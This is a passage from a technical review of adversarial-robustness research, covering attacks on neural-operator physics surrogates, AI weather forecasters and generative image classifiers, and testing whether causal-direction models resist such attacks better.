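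Suppose a space with 10,000 dimensions contains 100 clusters, with each cluster's centre 100 units from the origin and in a direction at right angles to all the others. Any two centres are about 141 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest centre can withstand a change of up to about 70 to an image at a centre. A linear classifier that adds up the evidence from all 100 directions, counting half the clusters as positive and half as negative, would also classify every centre correctly. But an attacker could move an image at a centre by 1 unit against its label in each of the 100 directions. This would change the classifier's score by 100, enough to cancel the evidence from the image's own cluster, although the L2 size of the change is only √100 = 10.

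Frei and colleagues showed that two-layer networks trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps share this weakness. With d input dimensions and k clusters, some two-layer network can almost always withstand changes up to √d/8. Training instead produces a network that can be fooled by a change on the order of √(d/k), so the gap widens as the number of clusters grows. Making the network wider doesn't remove the problem. A single change, added or subtracted depending on the label, fools the network on nearly every input, and the same change works on every network that training could converge to.

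*Feature Averaging* (2024) also attributes fragility on such clustered data to a bias of gradient descent. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) finds that neurons tend to learn only the average direction of each class, and that changing the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted inputs, can make training favour robust networks instead. This change does not alter the causal direction of the task. The theory covers shallow networks and simple clusters, so it may not explain the fragility of large image classifiers.

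## Adversarial examples in models that predict effects from causes

Training can leave a network fragile even when a robust one exists, and that result does not assume the task is anticausal. Prediction 3 is that causal tasks still have fewer adversarial examples than anticausal ones. The evidence in 2018 seemed to support this prediction. Kilbertus and colleagues knew of only one apparent attack on a causal model, by Kos, Fischer and Song, and they disputed that it counted.

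The evidence also depended on which models researchers had tested. Sun's *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025, revised 2026) points out that most attacks were designed for classifiers, where an attacker can assume that a small alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. Researchers have since attacked models of fluids, heat and weather, where the causal direction is hardly in dispute. None of these researchers set out to test prediction 3, but their results are relevant to it.

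### Why neural operators are a good test

A neural operator is a network that learns the forward map from a physical system's inputs to its solution, for example from a fluid's velocity at every point now to its velocity a second later. Engineers train it on the output of a numerical solver, a program that solves the governing equations, and then use it as a fast substitute for the solver. In one study described below, the solver took 45 to 90 minutes per case, while the networks took about two milliseconds.

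Neural operators are a better test of prediction 3 than photograph classifiers. A fluid's earlier state clearly causes its later state, whereas classifying photographs that people have annotated may or may not be a causal task. A neural operator's input often has dozens or thousands of values, so small changes can add up as they do in an image. Most usefully, the solver can calculate the right answer for an altered input.

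Many of the governing equations are also well-posed, so their solutions change continuously with the input. Diffusion is a simple example. If a ripple repeats k times around a loop of length 2π, diffusion multiplies its height by

e^(−νk²t)

where ν is the viscosity and t is the time. With ν = 0.1 and t = 1, a ripple with k = 5 shrinks to 8% of its height and one with k = 10 to about 0.005%. If someone adds the finer ripple to the input and a model's output changes noticeably, the model is wrong, because the true output barely moves. The inverse problem is ill-posed: working back to the initial state multiplies the finer ripple by about 22,000.

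But continuity does not limit how much the output can change. Some well-posed equations greatly amplify small differences in the input, and an attacker's changes may not be small. A large change in a model's output is therefore an error only to the extent that the solver's output does not change to match.

### An attack on a model of a heat exchanger

Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, trained four neural operators to predict the pressure and velocity of fluid throughout a heat exchanger. The 102 inputs were the fluid's velocity and temperature at the inlet and the heat flowing through the wall at 100 points. On ordinary test cases, the models' errors were 1.3% to 1.5%. The researchers then replaced one to ten inputs, keeping each new value within one standard deviation of the training average. Depending on the model, the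 worst attack changed the output by 37% to 63%.

*Beyond Uniform Sampling*, a follow-up by Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), states that models with errors below 10⁻⁵ lost five orders of magnitude in accuracy when fewer than 1% of their inputs changed. The original study does not report a loss that large. Its figures amount to a 25- to 42-fold increase in error, and the follow-up gives the original percentages in its background section.

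Even the smaller increase may not all be error. Roy and colleagues measured how far each attacked prediction was from the model's own earlier prediction, and did not rerun the solver. Every successful single-input attack on three of the four models replaced the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature. Fluid that enters faster has a different velocity and pressure along the channel, so an accurate model's output should change too. A random choice of one input out of 102 picks the inlet velocity or temperature only 2% of the time, which may explain why random replacements seldom succeeded. The researchers take the low success rate as evidence of a structural weakness.

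They also prove that accuracy does not remove the vulnerability they measure. As a model's values and slopes approach those of the true mechanism, the change an attacker can cause approaches a fixed amount, roughly the size of the alteration multiplied by the mechanism's strongest response to any single input. They conclude that accurate approximation unavoidably makes a model vulnerable, though by the same measure the solver itself would be vulnerable.

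Some of the models must still have been wrong, because they gave different outputs for the same altered inputs. If all four had followed the solver closely, their outputs would have been nearly the same. Single-input attacks designed for a model called S-DeepONet worked on that model 83% of the time, but on the others only 2% to 6% of the time. By replacing three inputs, attackers could change S-DeepONet's output by more than 30% in 94.5% of test cases, compared with 25.2% for POD-DeepONet, which builds its output from a small set of fixed patterns.

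The training data may explain why S-DeepONet failed. Every heat profile was half of a sine wave, close to zero at both ends of the channel, so its peak determined all 100 values. S-DeepONet reads these values in order, and attacks on it mostly targeted the last few, where they replaced a value near zero with one of at least 6,285 watts per square metre. No training profile contained an isolated jump, so the model had no data on how the fluid would respond to one. The altered values were within the training distribution only when taken separately, although Roy and colleagues describe the altered inputs as lying within it.

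### Recomputing the right answer after each change

Sun separates a model's errors from its correct responses by running the solver again on the altered input. The study compares three kinds of attack, each of which maximizes the difference between the model's output on the altered input and a reference value. The first uses the model's output on the original input as the reference, and the second uses the solver's answer for the original input. The third, a solver-integrated attack, uses the solver's answer for the altered input, and chooses the next alteration based on how the solver responds to small changes. For a perfect model, the third difference would be zero, while the other two could be large.

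Suppose the true output is 5·x1, a model computes 5·x1 + x2, and an attacker can move the input a distance of 1. Moving almost entirely along x1 changes the model's output the most, by 5.1, but the error is only 0.2 because the true output also changes by 4.9. Moving only along x2 changes the model's output by 1, and all of that change is error.

Sun found the same pattern in three standard problems: Burgers' equation, a simplified model of a fluid moving in one dimension; Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material; and the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow more fully, here in two dimensions. The table gives the average error after each attack, measured against the solver's new answer. Units differ between the problems, so errors can be compared only within the same problem.

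| Problem and attack limit | Attack on the model's output alone | Attack using the solver's old answer | Solver-integrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, limit 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers, limit 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy, 100 cells changed | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Darcy, 875 cells changed | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes, limit 8 | 65 | 60 | 127 |
| Navier–Stokes, limit 64 | 191 | 89 | 325 |

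In the Burgers problem, raising the limit eightfold did not help an attacker who only tried to change the model's output, because the solver's output changed with it. This gives some support to premise 2, that a model which approximates a mechanism inherits its stability, at least for the input changes to which the mechanism responds most strongly. The solver-integrated attack found other input changes that made the two outputs diverge. In the Burgers and Navier–Stokes problems, these changes were visibly finer ripples. For one Navier–Stokes input, the error rose about 7.6-fold, from 34.8 to 263.9.

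These are adversarial examples in a causal task by a strict standard, because the correct answer is recomputed and the model still departs from it. They refute the 2019 suggestion that such examples might be impossible. Such examples may still be harder to find in a limited sense, because an attacker who does not know how the true answer will change may use most of the permitted alteration on changes that the model handles correctly. An attacker of an image classifier does not have this problem, because the true class stays the same.

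In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy and colleagues also measured a model's error against the output of a rerun solver, using Burgers' equation with 64 input points. The error was 3.27% on ordinary inputs and 12.15% under attack. The attacker added a smooth bump that covered about 30% of the points and could be 30% to 60% as high as the input's typical peak. This change is much larger than those that fool image classifiers, so the result gives little evidence about the effect of tiny changes.

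### Attacks on weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is a causal task too, because today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's. AI forecasting models such as Google's GenCast learn this relationship from past weather instead of solving physical equations. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) chose 100 populous places and random dates in 2022 and altered GenCast's input two days before each date. They limited the added noise to 0.25% of the typical error in a short-range forecast.

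| Forecast quantity | Average false increase at the largest alteration | Chance of detection at the smallest alteration that produced a false extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 30.7 metres per second | 3.07% |
| Temperature | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rainfall over 12 hours | 221 mm | 0.20% |

The detection figures assume a defender who knows exactly how much natural noise to expect, which no real forecaster does. The attacks could also hide real events. They removed the heavy rain from the forecast for Cyclone Amphan in 2020 and shifted Hurricane Katrina's predicted path away from New Orleans.

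These forecasts failed badly when compared with the weather that actually followed, which is what matters to anyone relying on them. But the attacker falsified only the record of the atmosphere. Prediction 3 requires comparing the forecasts with the weather that would have followed if the atmosphere really had been in the altered state. Imgrund and colleagues did not run a physics-based model from the altered states, so their figures combine GenCast's errors with the atmosphere's own sensitivity. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) draws a similar distinction between physically plausible changes in the atmosphere and perturbations that exploit artefacts of a model.

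The atmosphere is chaotic, so its share of the effect could be substantial. In the altered forecast for Amphan, the storm dropped its rain over the ocean and weakened before reaching land, which Imgrund and colleagues consider plausible. A small difference in its surroundings might also change a real storm's course. The false heat is harder to explain this way. The average rise of 24.6 °C was for randomly chosen dates, with no sign that extreme heat was already close. When the researchers tried to hide a European heat wave in 2006, the forecast showed only 5 °C to 10 °C around the North Sea. Differences smaller than ordinary forecast error would be unlikely to move the real atmosphere that far in two days, so much of the effect is probably GenCast's error. Rerunning a few of the altered states in a physics-based model would give a better estimate of how much.

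Comparing chosen perturbations with random ones cannot show whether a model's sensitivity is a flaw. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that random noise hardly affects the average of many forecasts from a model called FourCastNet, whereas perturbations chosen by an attacker can change its forecasts greatly. A perfect model could show the same contrast, because a random change to n numbers typically has only about 1/√n of its length in any particular direction. GenCast's input has more than 5 million numbers, so a random change would have about 1/2,200 of its length in the direction to which the atmosphere is most sensitive. Averaging many forecasts also cancels some of the differences between them.

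The limit on the attacker also matters. In their first experiment, Arif and colleagues allowed changes of any size and made a 24-hour forecast look more like the weather 120 hours ahead than the weather that actually followed. But an attacker with no limit could enter the weather from four days later, and even a perfect model would produce the requested forecast. Their later attacks, which changed only the temperature or only the area over South America, are more informative but also lack a comparison with the true response.

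Attackers do not always succeed. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes attempts to redirect the tropical cyclones predicted by GraphCast, another AI weather model. The attacks could not produce some of the desired tracks within the limit, and GraphCast may be unable to produce some forecasts from any permitted input. These failures could mean that GraphCast is stable, or just that the limit was strict and the targets were distant. For one storm, the desired tracks were on average 440 km from the original ones.

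### Causal tasks without a solver

Predicting a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence is also causal, because the sequence largely determines how the protein folds. The right answer is much harder to recompute here, since replacing one amino acid may leave the structure almost intact or prevent the protein from folding, and it can take a laboratory experiment to find out which. A sharp change in a model's prediction may therefore be correct, and counting such changes would miss cases where the prediction should have changed but didn't.

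The same difficulty affects earlier attacks on models that predict quantities or future values. Sun reviews several from 2018 to 2023 and finds that they used either the original answer or the model's own output as the reference, because the researchers could not calculate the correct answer for the changed input. Some of those tasks may be causal, but the attacks don't show whether a model is fragile or is correctly following a mechanism in which a small change in the cause produces a large change in the effect.

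### The reply that the model is a poor approximation

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that all of these failures come from imperfect approximation, as the 2021 footnote allows. For neural operators this is true by definition, because Sun measures error as the distance between the model and the solver. Therefore, no single attack can refute the hypothesis.

Better training also appears to reduce these failures. When Sun retrained models on attacked inputs with recomputed answers, the extra error an attack could cause fell by about two-thirds in the Burgers problem and by more than four-fifths in Darcy flow. Recomputing the answers was important in the Burgers problem, where training on randomly altered inputs paired with their old answers made the extra error nearly five times as large as before, because it taught the model to ignore real changes in the cause. The same training did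 no such harm in Darcy flow.

In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy and colleagues reduced the error under attack from 12.15% to 0.83% by choosing training examples near the model's weak points and adding a layer that filters the input. They used no more than the original 600 simulations. But the improved model's error on ordinary inputs was 1.21%, higher than its error under attack. An attacker can leave an input unchanged, so the worst-case error on any set of inputs cannot be lower than the ordinary error on that set. Either the two figures come from different inputs or the search for attacks did not find the strongest ones, and the true worst-case error may be above 0.83%.

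However, this reply applies to anticausal tasks as well as causal ones. Richardson and Weiss found convolutional networks that were much more fragile than the Bayes-optimal classifier for the same artificial images, so those networks also approximated that classifier poorly. If poor approximation explains the failures of causal models, it also explains the failures of those image classifiers, and causal direction does not explain either set of failures.

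Prediction 3 is still testable if it is a claim about how good the approximations are. With the same data and the same kind of network, a model of the forward mechanism should have a smaller error under attack than a model of its inverse. An attack multiplied the error by 3.7 in the Burgers test with 64 points and by 7.6 in Sun's Navier–Stokes example, but these figures don't test the prediction because neither study also attacked an inverse model of the same system.

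Researchers could use diffusion to compare the two directions directly, by training one network to predict the final state from the initial state and another to do the reverse, with the same simulations and the same number of inputs and outputs. They would have to decide whether to recompute the right answer after an attack. If they recompute it for both networks, the test measures only how well each network approximates the true mapping. If they keep the original answer, as in attacks on images, even perfect models can fail. Adding a ripple with k = 5 to the input changes a perfect forward model's output by 8% of the ripple's height and a perfect inverse model's output by about 12 times its height.

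In that second version, the forward model has an advantage because diffusion smooths out small differences, which not every mechanism does. If a mechanism doubles one component of the cause and halves another, both the forward map and its inverse can double a small change. A fair test would therefore need to include several systems, some of which enlarge small differences as the atmosphere does, and recompute the answers in both directions.

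## Classifying images by modelling how each class produces them

Neural operators predict effects from causes, but attackers can still fool them. Prediction 4, that generative classifiers are more robust, applies to tasks that remain anticausal. A generative classifier learns how each class produces images and picks the class that best explains a given image. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups built such classifiers for small images and attacked them.

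### Searching for a cause that reproduces the image

The search procedure that Kilbertus and colleagues described in 2018 is an idealised version of such a classifier. It runs the mechanism on one cause after another until the output matches the image exactly. They reasoned that the procedure cannot be fooled, because each cause has one label and produces one effect.

Suppose an image has three pixels and there are only two causes. An upright stroke, labelled 1, produces (0, 1, 0), and a hooked stroke, labelled 7, produces (1, 1, 0). Given (1, 1, 0), the search returns 7. If an attacker changes the first pixel to 0.99, no cause matches and the search returns nothing. An attacker can do this to any image, so the search has a robust accuracy of zero however small the permitted change is.

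An obvious fix is to accept the closest match instead of an exact one. The two images are a distance of 1 apart, so the closest match stays correct after any change with an L2 size below 0.5. More generally, the limit is half the smallest distance between images of different classes, much like the guarantee that Richardson and Weiss derived for their symmetric case. If a hooked stroke could also produce (0.1, 1, 0), a change of just over 0.05 could make the classifier label that 7 as a 1, even with a perfect model of the mechanism. The mechanism is useful because nobody has a complete list of possible images and their labels, which would give the same answers.

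Kilbertus and colleagues argue that no rendering of a teapot will resemble a slightly noisy picture of a cat, unless an attacker can exploit flaws in the renderer. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how different cats and teapots look, and it does not follow from the direction of causation between class and image.

Trying every cause also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 objects, 64,800 viewing angles, ten distances and 100 kinds of lighting, the classifier would have to render 64.8 billion images, which would take about two years at a thousand images per second. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest that an ordinary trained network could propose likely causes for the mechanism to check. An attacker who fooled that network could delay the search but could not make a wrong cause pass the check. But if the search had to stop early, it might not reach the right cause.

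Real cameras add noise, so even the right cause rarely reproduces a photograph exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues describe Bayesian inference as a version of the search that allows for this noise by favouring causes that give the observed image a high probability. The mechanism usually has to be learned too, which they admit may be hard.

They cited four defences that use a learned model to generate a close match for the input as evidence that the approach works. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already published a re-evaluation in 2018. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) cites it and lists three of the four among defences that had proved ineffective. Those defences passed the generated image to an ordinary discriminative classifier, which attackers could still fool.

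### A separate model for each digit

Schott and colleagues left out the final discriminative classifier. Their method, analysis by synthesis, is the one Schölkopf cited in 2019 as early support for the hypothesis. They describe their aim as learning a causal model of the inputs, for instance that cats have four legs and two pointed ears, and then checking whether that model could have generated a given image. For handwritten digits, the method works as follows:

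1. Train ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit, using only images of that digit. Each decoder turns a code of eight numbers into an image.
2. For a new image, try 8,000 random codes in each of the ten models, and improve the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Score each digit by how closely its best image matches the input, with a penalty for unusual codes.
4. Choose the digit with the highest score.

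The score for a digit is roughly

−(distance between the input and the digit's best image)² / (2σ²) − penalty for an unusual code

where σ sets how much mismatch the model tolerates. Schott and colleagues use the encoders only in training, because an encoder is itself a network that attackers can fool.

Schott and colleagues turn the scores into probabilities by converting each score to a positive weight, adding a small constant to every weight, and dividing by the total. If the constant is 0.01 and one digit has a weight of 1 while the other nine have almost none, that digit's probability is 1.01/1.10, or about 92%. For an image of random noise, the largest weight might be only 0.0001. That digit could get a probability near 100% without the constant, but gets about 10% with it. The constant makes the classifier less confident about unrecognisable images, but it never changes which digit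 is most probable, so it does not affect robust accuracy.

The classifier models images in the same direction as the process that produces them, from class to image, but it may represent the steps in between quite differently. The eight numbers need not correspond to anything in the writer's mind or hand.

Because the score depends on distance, Schott and colleagues could calculate how large a change to an image the classifier is guaranteed to withstand. In a simplified example without the penalty for unusual codes, the right digit's best image is at distance 1 from the input and the best image of any other digit is at distance 4. A change of size r can increase the first distance to at most 1 + r and reduce the second to no less than 4 − r, so the answer cannot change while r is below 1.5. The full formula includes the penalty, which lowers the guarantee. Over the MNIST test images, the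 guaranteed L2 size averages 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with similar accuracy. The calculation assumes that the search finds the closest image each wrong model can produce. If it misses one, the calculated guarantee is too large.

### Results for three kinds of attack

Schott and colleagues compared their classifier with the most successful defence at the time, a classifier that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained against L∞ attacks of up to 0.3. They measured attack size in three ways, adding the L0 norm, which is the number of pixels changed. They also tested a version of analysis by synthesis that rounds every pixel to black or white, and an ordinary network with the same rounding. The table gives robust accuracy, with the median size of the smallest successful attack in brackets.

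| Classifier | L2, limit 1.5 | L∞, limit 0.3 | L0, limit 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8% (1.1) | 0% (0.08) | 19% (9) |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 3% (0.9) | 64% (0.34) | 38% (11) |
| Nearest neighbour | 53% (1.5) | 22% (0.19) | 34% (10) |
| Adversarially trained network | 35% (1.4) | 88% (0.34) | 0% (4) |
| Analysis by synthesis | 80% (2.3) | 8% (0.23) | 78% (22) |
| Analysis by synthesis with rounding | 39% (1.3) | 77% (0.44) | 82% (36) |

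Before any attack, the nearest-neighbour classifier was 96.9% accurate and the others 98.5% to 99.1%. Adversarial training helped most against the kind of attack used in training, and left the network more vulnerable than an ordinary one to attacks that change a few pixels. Analysis by synthesis did much better against L2 and L0 attacks but had 8% robust accuracy under the L∞ limit. That limit allows a change of 0.3 to each of the 784 pixels, which has an L2 size of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, far more than the 2.3 that was typically enough to fool the model.

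Rounding accounts for most of the improvement under the L∞ limit. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 cannot push such a pixel past the halfway point. Rounding alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%. Modelling each digit added only 8 percentage points without rounding and 13 with it. Against L2 attacks, modelling added 72 and 36 points, so the generative approach seems to have made a real difference there. Part of that gain may come from comparing images by distance, since the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 53% without modelling the digits.

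Many of the smallest successful attacks on analysis by synthesis produced images that looked halfway between two digits. These images are barely adversarial examples, because people might also disagree about which digit they show. Attacks on the adversarially trained network were visible too, but the changes made little sense to people.

An attacker cannot easily calculate gradients through a search over 80,000 random codes. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given their classifier an unfair advantage. They therefore estimated gradients numerically, tried attacks that use only the classifier's answers, and designed an attack that moves the input towards the best image of a wrong digit. The strongest attack of each type left L2 robust accuracy at 83% to 85%, and all the attacks combined left 80%. The similar results across the three types are somewhat reassuring, but a better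 attack could still lower the figure. The method also did not extend easily to photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it was only 54% accurate without any attack.

### Changing the model's direction with the same data

Analysis by synthesis differs from an ordinary network in many ways besides its direction. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) makes a closer comparison, between seven classifiers trained on the same images with similar networks. Each uses a hidden code z, and they differ in the order they generate the image x, the class y and z. Li and colleagues call the generative ones deep Bayes classifiers.

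Several of the models match the ways of collecting digits described earlier, although they were not built to test Schölkopf's hypothesis. In their names, G means generative, D means discriminative, and B, for bottleneck, means that the code is the only link between image and class. GFY and GBY generate the class first, as in dictation. In GBZ, a hidden factor produces both the image and the class, as in self-recording. DFX and DBX start from the image, as in annotation.

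The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly after each of two L∞ attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps that each increase the error, and the momentum attack also carries over some of the direction of earlier steps.

| Model | Order of generation | Digits, PGD, limit 0.2 | Digits, momentum, limit 0.3 | Aeroplanes and frogs, PGD, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
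| GFZ | z → y; z and y → x | 37.7 | 9.0 | 67.7 |
| GFY | y → z; y and z → x | 27.4 | 6.8 | 67.9 |
| GBZ | z → y; z → x | 57.4 | 5.6 | 83.9 |
| GBY | y → z → x | 35.9 | 1.5 | 67.3 |
| DFX | x → z; x and z → y | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| DFZ | z → x; x and z → y | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| DBX | x → z → y | 18.3 | 19.7 | 4.2 |

Li and colleagues used only the aeroplane and frog images from CIFAR-10 because two of their generative models were less than 50% accurate on the full ten-class task. Even on this easier task, the generative models were 89% to 92% accurate before any attack, compared with 95% to 96% for the discriminative ones. The attacks used only images that every model had classified correctly, so this difference does not directly affect the last column.

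Under PGD, every generative model beat every discriminative model in both tasks, as prediction 4 implies. But under the momentum attack on digits with a limit of 0.3, DBX did much better than all the generative models. No generative model exceeded 9% accuracy, whereas the adversarially trained network had reached 88% in Schott and colleagues' tests with the same limit.

The two attacks also gave very different results for GBZ. With a limit of 0.3, its accuracy was 32.5% under PGD and 5.6% under the momentum attack, so PGD must have missed many successful perturbations. The first attacks missed others because they didn't account for randomness in the models, which average over ten randomly drawn codes. When Li and colleagues allowed for this in the PGD attack on digits with a limit of 0.2, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 35.5% for GBZ and from 35.9% to 22.0% for GBY, but only from 18.3% to 17.0%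 for DBX. GBY's lead over DBX shrank from about 18 percentage points to five.

The size of the code could matter as much as the model's direction. Under a weaker, one-step attack on digits with a limit of 0.3, reducing DBX's code from 128 numbers to 16 raised its accuracy from 20.1% to 76.4%, compared with 62.0% for the best generative model. A small code may discard details that an attacker could use, whatever the model's direction.

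Li and colleagues also checked whether their classifiers seemed robust only because they hid useful gradients from the attacker. They tried attacks that copied the classifier with another network, and attacks that estimated gradients from its outputs. These did worse than attacks using the true gradients, so Li and colleagues concluded that hidden gradients were unlikely to explain the robustness. The comparison does not rule out that a stronger, untried attack could succeed.

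### An adaptive attack on the most robust deep Bayes model

Researchers rarely tested defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen recent defences they examined. One was GBZ, which Li and colleagues had found to be the most robust deep Bayes model.

They already had a reason to doubt the earlier evaluation, because the original attacks did not reduce accuracy on digits to zero even with an L∞ limit of 0.5. That limit lets an attacker turn every pixel the same mid-grey, which makes all images identical and leaves a classifier little better than guessing. GBZ was still 27.2% accurate under the one-step attack, which shows that the attack was weak.

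Using the original code and models, Tramèr and colleagues first tried random alterations, which reduced accuracy on digits to below 50% after a few thousand attempts per image. They then noticed that the classifier misclassified the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, because it draws its codes at random. At 5%, someone who submits an unaltered image 14 times has about an even chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Drawing more codes would reduce this problem but make the classifier slower.

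To find more reliable attacks, they examined the four terms in each class's score. One measures how well the code reproduces the image, another how well it predicts the class, and two measure how probable the code is. Only the class-prediction term differed much between classes, so they ran PGD against that term alone, averaging over 100 random codes. Accuracy fell below 5% on digits with a perturbation limit of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03.

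The digit result mostly confirms what Li and colleagues had found, since their own momentum attack had left GBZ only 5.6% accurate. The CIFAR-10 result differs more from their findings. To classify all ten classes with about 90% accuracy, they had trained GBZ on features from VGG-16, a discriminative network, instead of pixels. Their momentum attack left this model 43.5% accurate with a limit of 0.02 and 29.1% accurate with a limit of 0.05.

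Li and colleagues had also added detectors that reject suspicious inputs, and found that their own attacks could not defeat both the classifier and a detector. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the classifier together with the detector that looks for unusual class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, they altered each image until its VGG-16 features matched those of an unaltered image from another class. The generative part then received features typical of the wrong class, and the attack always succeeded. On digits, each attack had about a 90% chance of success, which rose to 100% when they made the classifier draw the same codes every time.

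These attacks remove GBZ as evidence for prediction 4, but they are not a strong test of whether modelling p(x|y) helps. GBZ's term for reproducing the image barely affected which class it chose, so GBZ inferred a code from the image and a class from the code, much as a discriminative classifier does. In analysis by synthesis, how well the model reproduces the image for each class largely determines which class it chooses. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack that method, and left readers to test whether some of their attacks would work on it. They also did not attack the other deep Bayes models.

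### Confident mistakes by a nearly perfect model

Perhaps deep Bayes models are fragile only because they model images badly. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, showed that even a nearly perfect generative classifier can be fragile. Their proof uses two classes of points in a space with many dimensions. The following version has 100 dimensions, with distances measured from the centre:

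- Class A has 1% of its points within distance 1 and 99% in a thin shell between distances 1 and 1.1.
- Class B has 0.1% of its points within distance 1 and 99.9% in a distant shell between distances 2 and 3.

The classes are equally common, so a point within distance 1 has a 91% probability of belonging to A. Suppose a generative classifier models B perfectly but spreads A evenly over the ball of radius 1.1. In 100 dimensions, only 0.007% of that ball's volume is within distance 1. The classifier therefore underestimates how often A produces such points, and wrongly assigns them to B with 93% confidence.

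Like the model of town temperatures, the classifier is accurate on average but wrong in a small region. It misclassifies only the 1% of A's points that lie in the centre, so it is 99.5% accurate on ordinary data. But an attacker can move any point in A's thin shell into the centre with a change of at most 0.1. About half of all points are in that shell, so robust accuracy falls to about 50%. The correct answer for the altered points is still A, and under the classifier's model they are about 15 times as probable as the originals, so a detector that looks for improbable inputs would miss them. Fetaya and colleagues proved that such failures remain possible however close the model is to the true distribution by a standard measure.

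Fetaya and colleagues also tested flow models, which turn an image into a code through reversible steps and so allow p(x|y) to be calculated exactly. Training such a model to give real images a high probability does little to make it a good classifier, because knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to shortens its description by at most 3.3 bits, and a CIFAR-10 image takes more than 10,000 bits to describe. A flow model trained only to model images was 56.8% accurate on CIFAR-10. Adding a term that rewarded correct classification raised this to 83% or 84%, but made the model slightly worse at modelling images.

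Fetaya and colleagues describe their digit models as robust because a detector could reject most altered images, but the models do much worse when judged by robust accuracy. With an L2 limit of 1.5, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the digit classifiers on every image, though the detector caught nearly all of these attacks. The boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original, produced undetected errors on 36% to 43% of digits. A version designed to evade the detector failed on every digit but succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with a limit of 33/255.

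They blended pairs of images from different classes to find out why CIFAR-10 was so different. For digits, the blends were less probable under the model than real images, and only 0.5% of pairs produced blends that all got past the detector. For CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more probable than real images, and all of them got past the detector. An attacker could therefore move from one CIFAR-10 class to another without passing through images to which the model assigned low probability.

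They suspected that the cause was how much photographs vary in ways unrelated to the class, such as an animal's pose. To test this, they replaced the digits' black backgrounds with greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its blends now behaved like those from CIFAR-10. Fetaya and colleagues did not report attacks on these images, so the experiment explains the detector's failure better than the classifier's. The writer's choice of digit still caused the shape on the page, but adding an unrelated background removed an apparent advantage of generative modelling.

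### Small images since 2020

The MNIST results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2019, Fetaya and colleagues warned that success on MNIST may often not carry over to other images. None of the generative classifiers described here combined good accuracy on CIFAR-10 with robustness to attacks designed for them. Among these classifiers, the strongest remaining evidence for prediction 4 is the L2 robustness of analysis by synthesis on digits.

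Adversarial training proved more durable. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) lists it among the few defences that have kept any advantage under adaptive attack, although it describes the performance as poor. Adversarial training can make a discriminative network more robust without reversing the direction of the model or the task. The open question for prediction 4 was whether a much better model of images would make generative classifiers robust too. Researchers have since pursued this question with diffusion models.

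## Diffusion models as classifiers and the source of their robustness

Diffusion models produce much better photographs than the generative models that researchers attacked between 2018 and 2020, so they are a stronger test of prediction 4, that generative classifiers are more robust. Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images and having a network estimate each original from its noisy copy. If the network also receives the class as an input, it can classify new images without further training.

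### Classifying by removing noise

A diffusion classifier works in four steps:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. For each class in turn, give the network that class label and have it estimate the original image.
3. Measure the squared distance between each estimate and the image.
4. Repeat this at many noise levels and choose the class with the lowest weighted average error.

The score for a class y is therefore

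−average over noise levels of w(σ) × ‖h(x + σε, σ, y) − x‖²

where ε is random noise, σ is its strength, h is the network's estimate and w(σ) is a weight. Apart from a constant, the score is a lower bound on log p(x|y). If all classes are equally common, choosing the highest score approximates Bayes' rule. The approximation can fail if the bound is looser for the right class than for a wrong one.

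Suppose an image is a single number. Cats are normally distributed around 1 and dogs around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the image to classify is 0.5. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of the original is halfway between the noisy number and the class average. Its expected squared error is 0.31 with the label "cat" and 0.81 with the label "dog". If the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the errors are 0.0098 and 0.0100, because the noisy number is already a good estimate. The label makes the most difference when noise hides much of the image.

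The errors also vary with the random noise. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by using the same noisy copies for every class, so that an unusually difficult copy affects all the scores. Eight noise levels were then enough to keep the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

### Moving the image before scoring it

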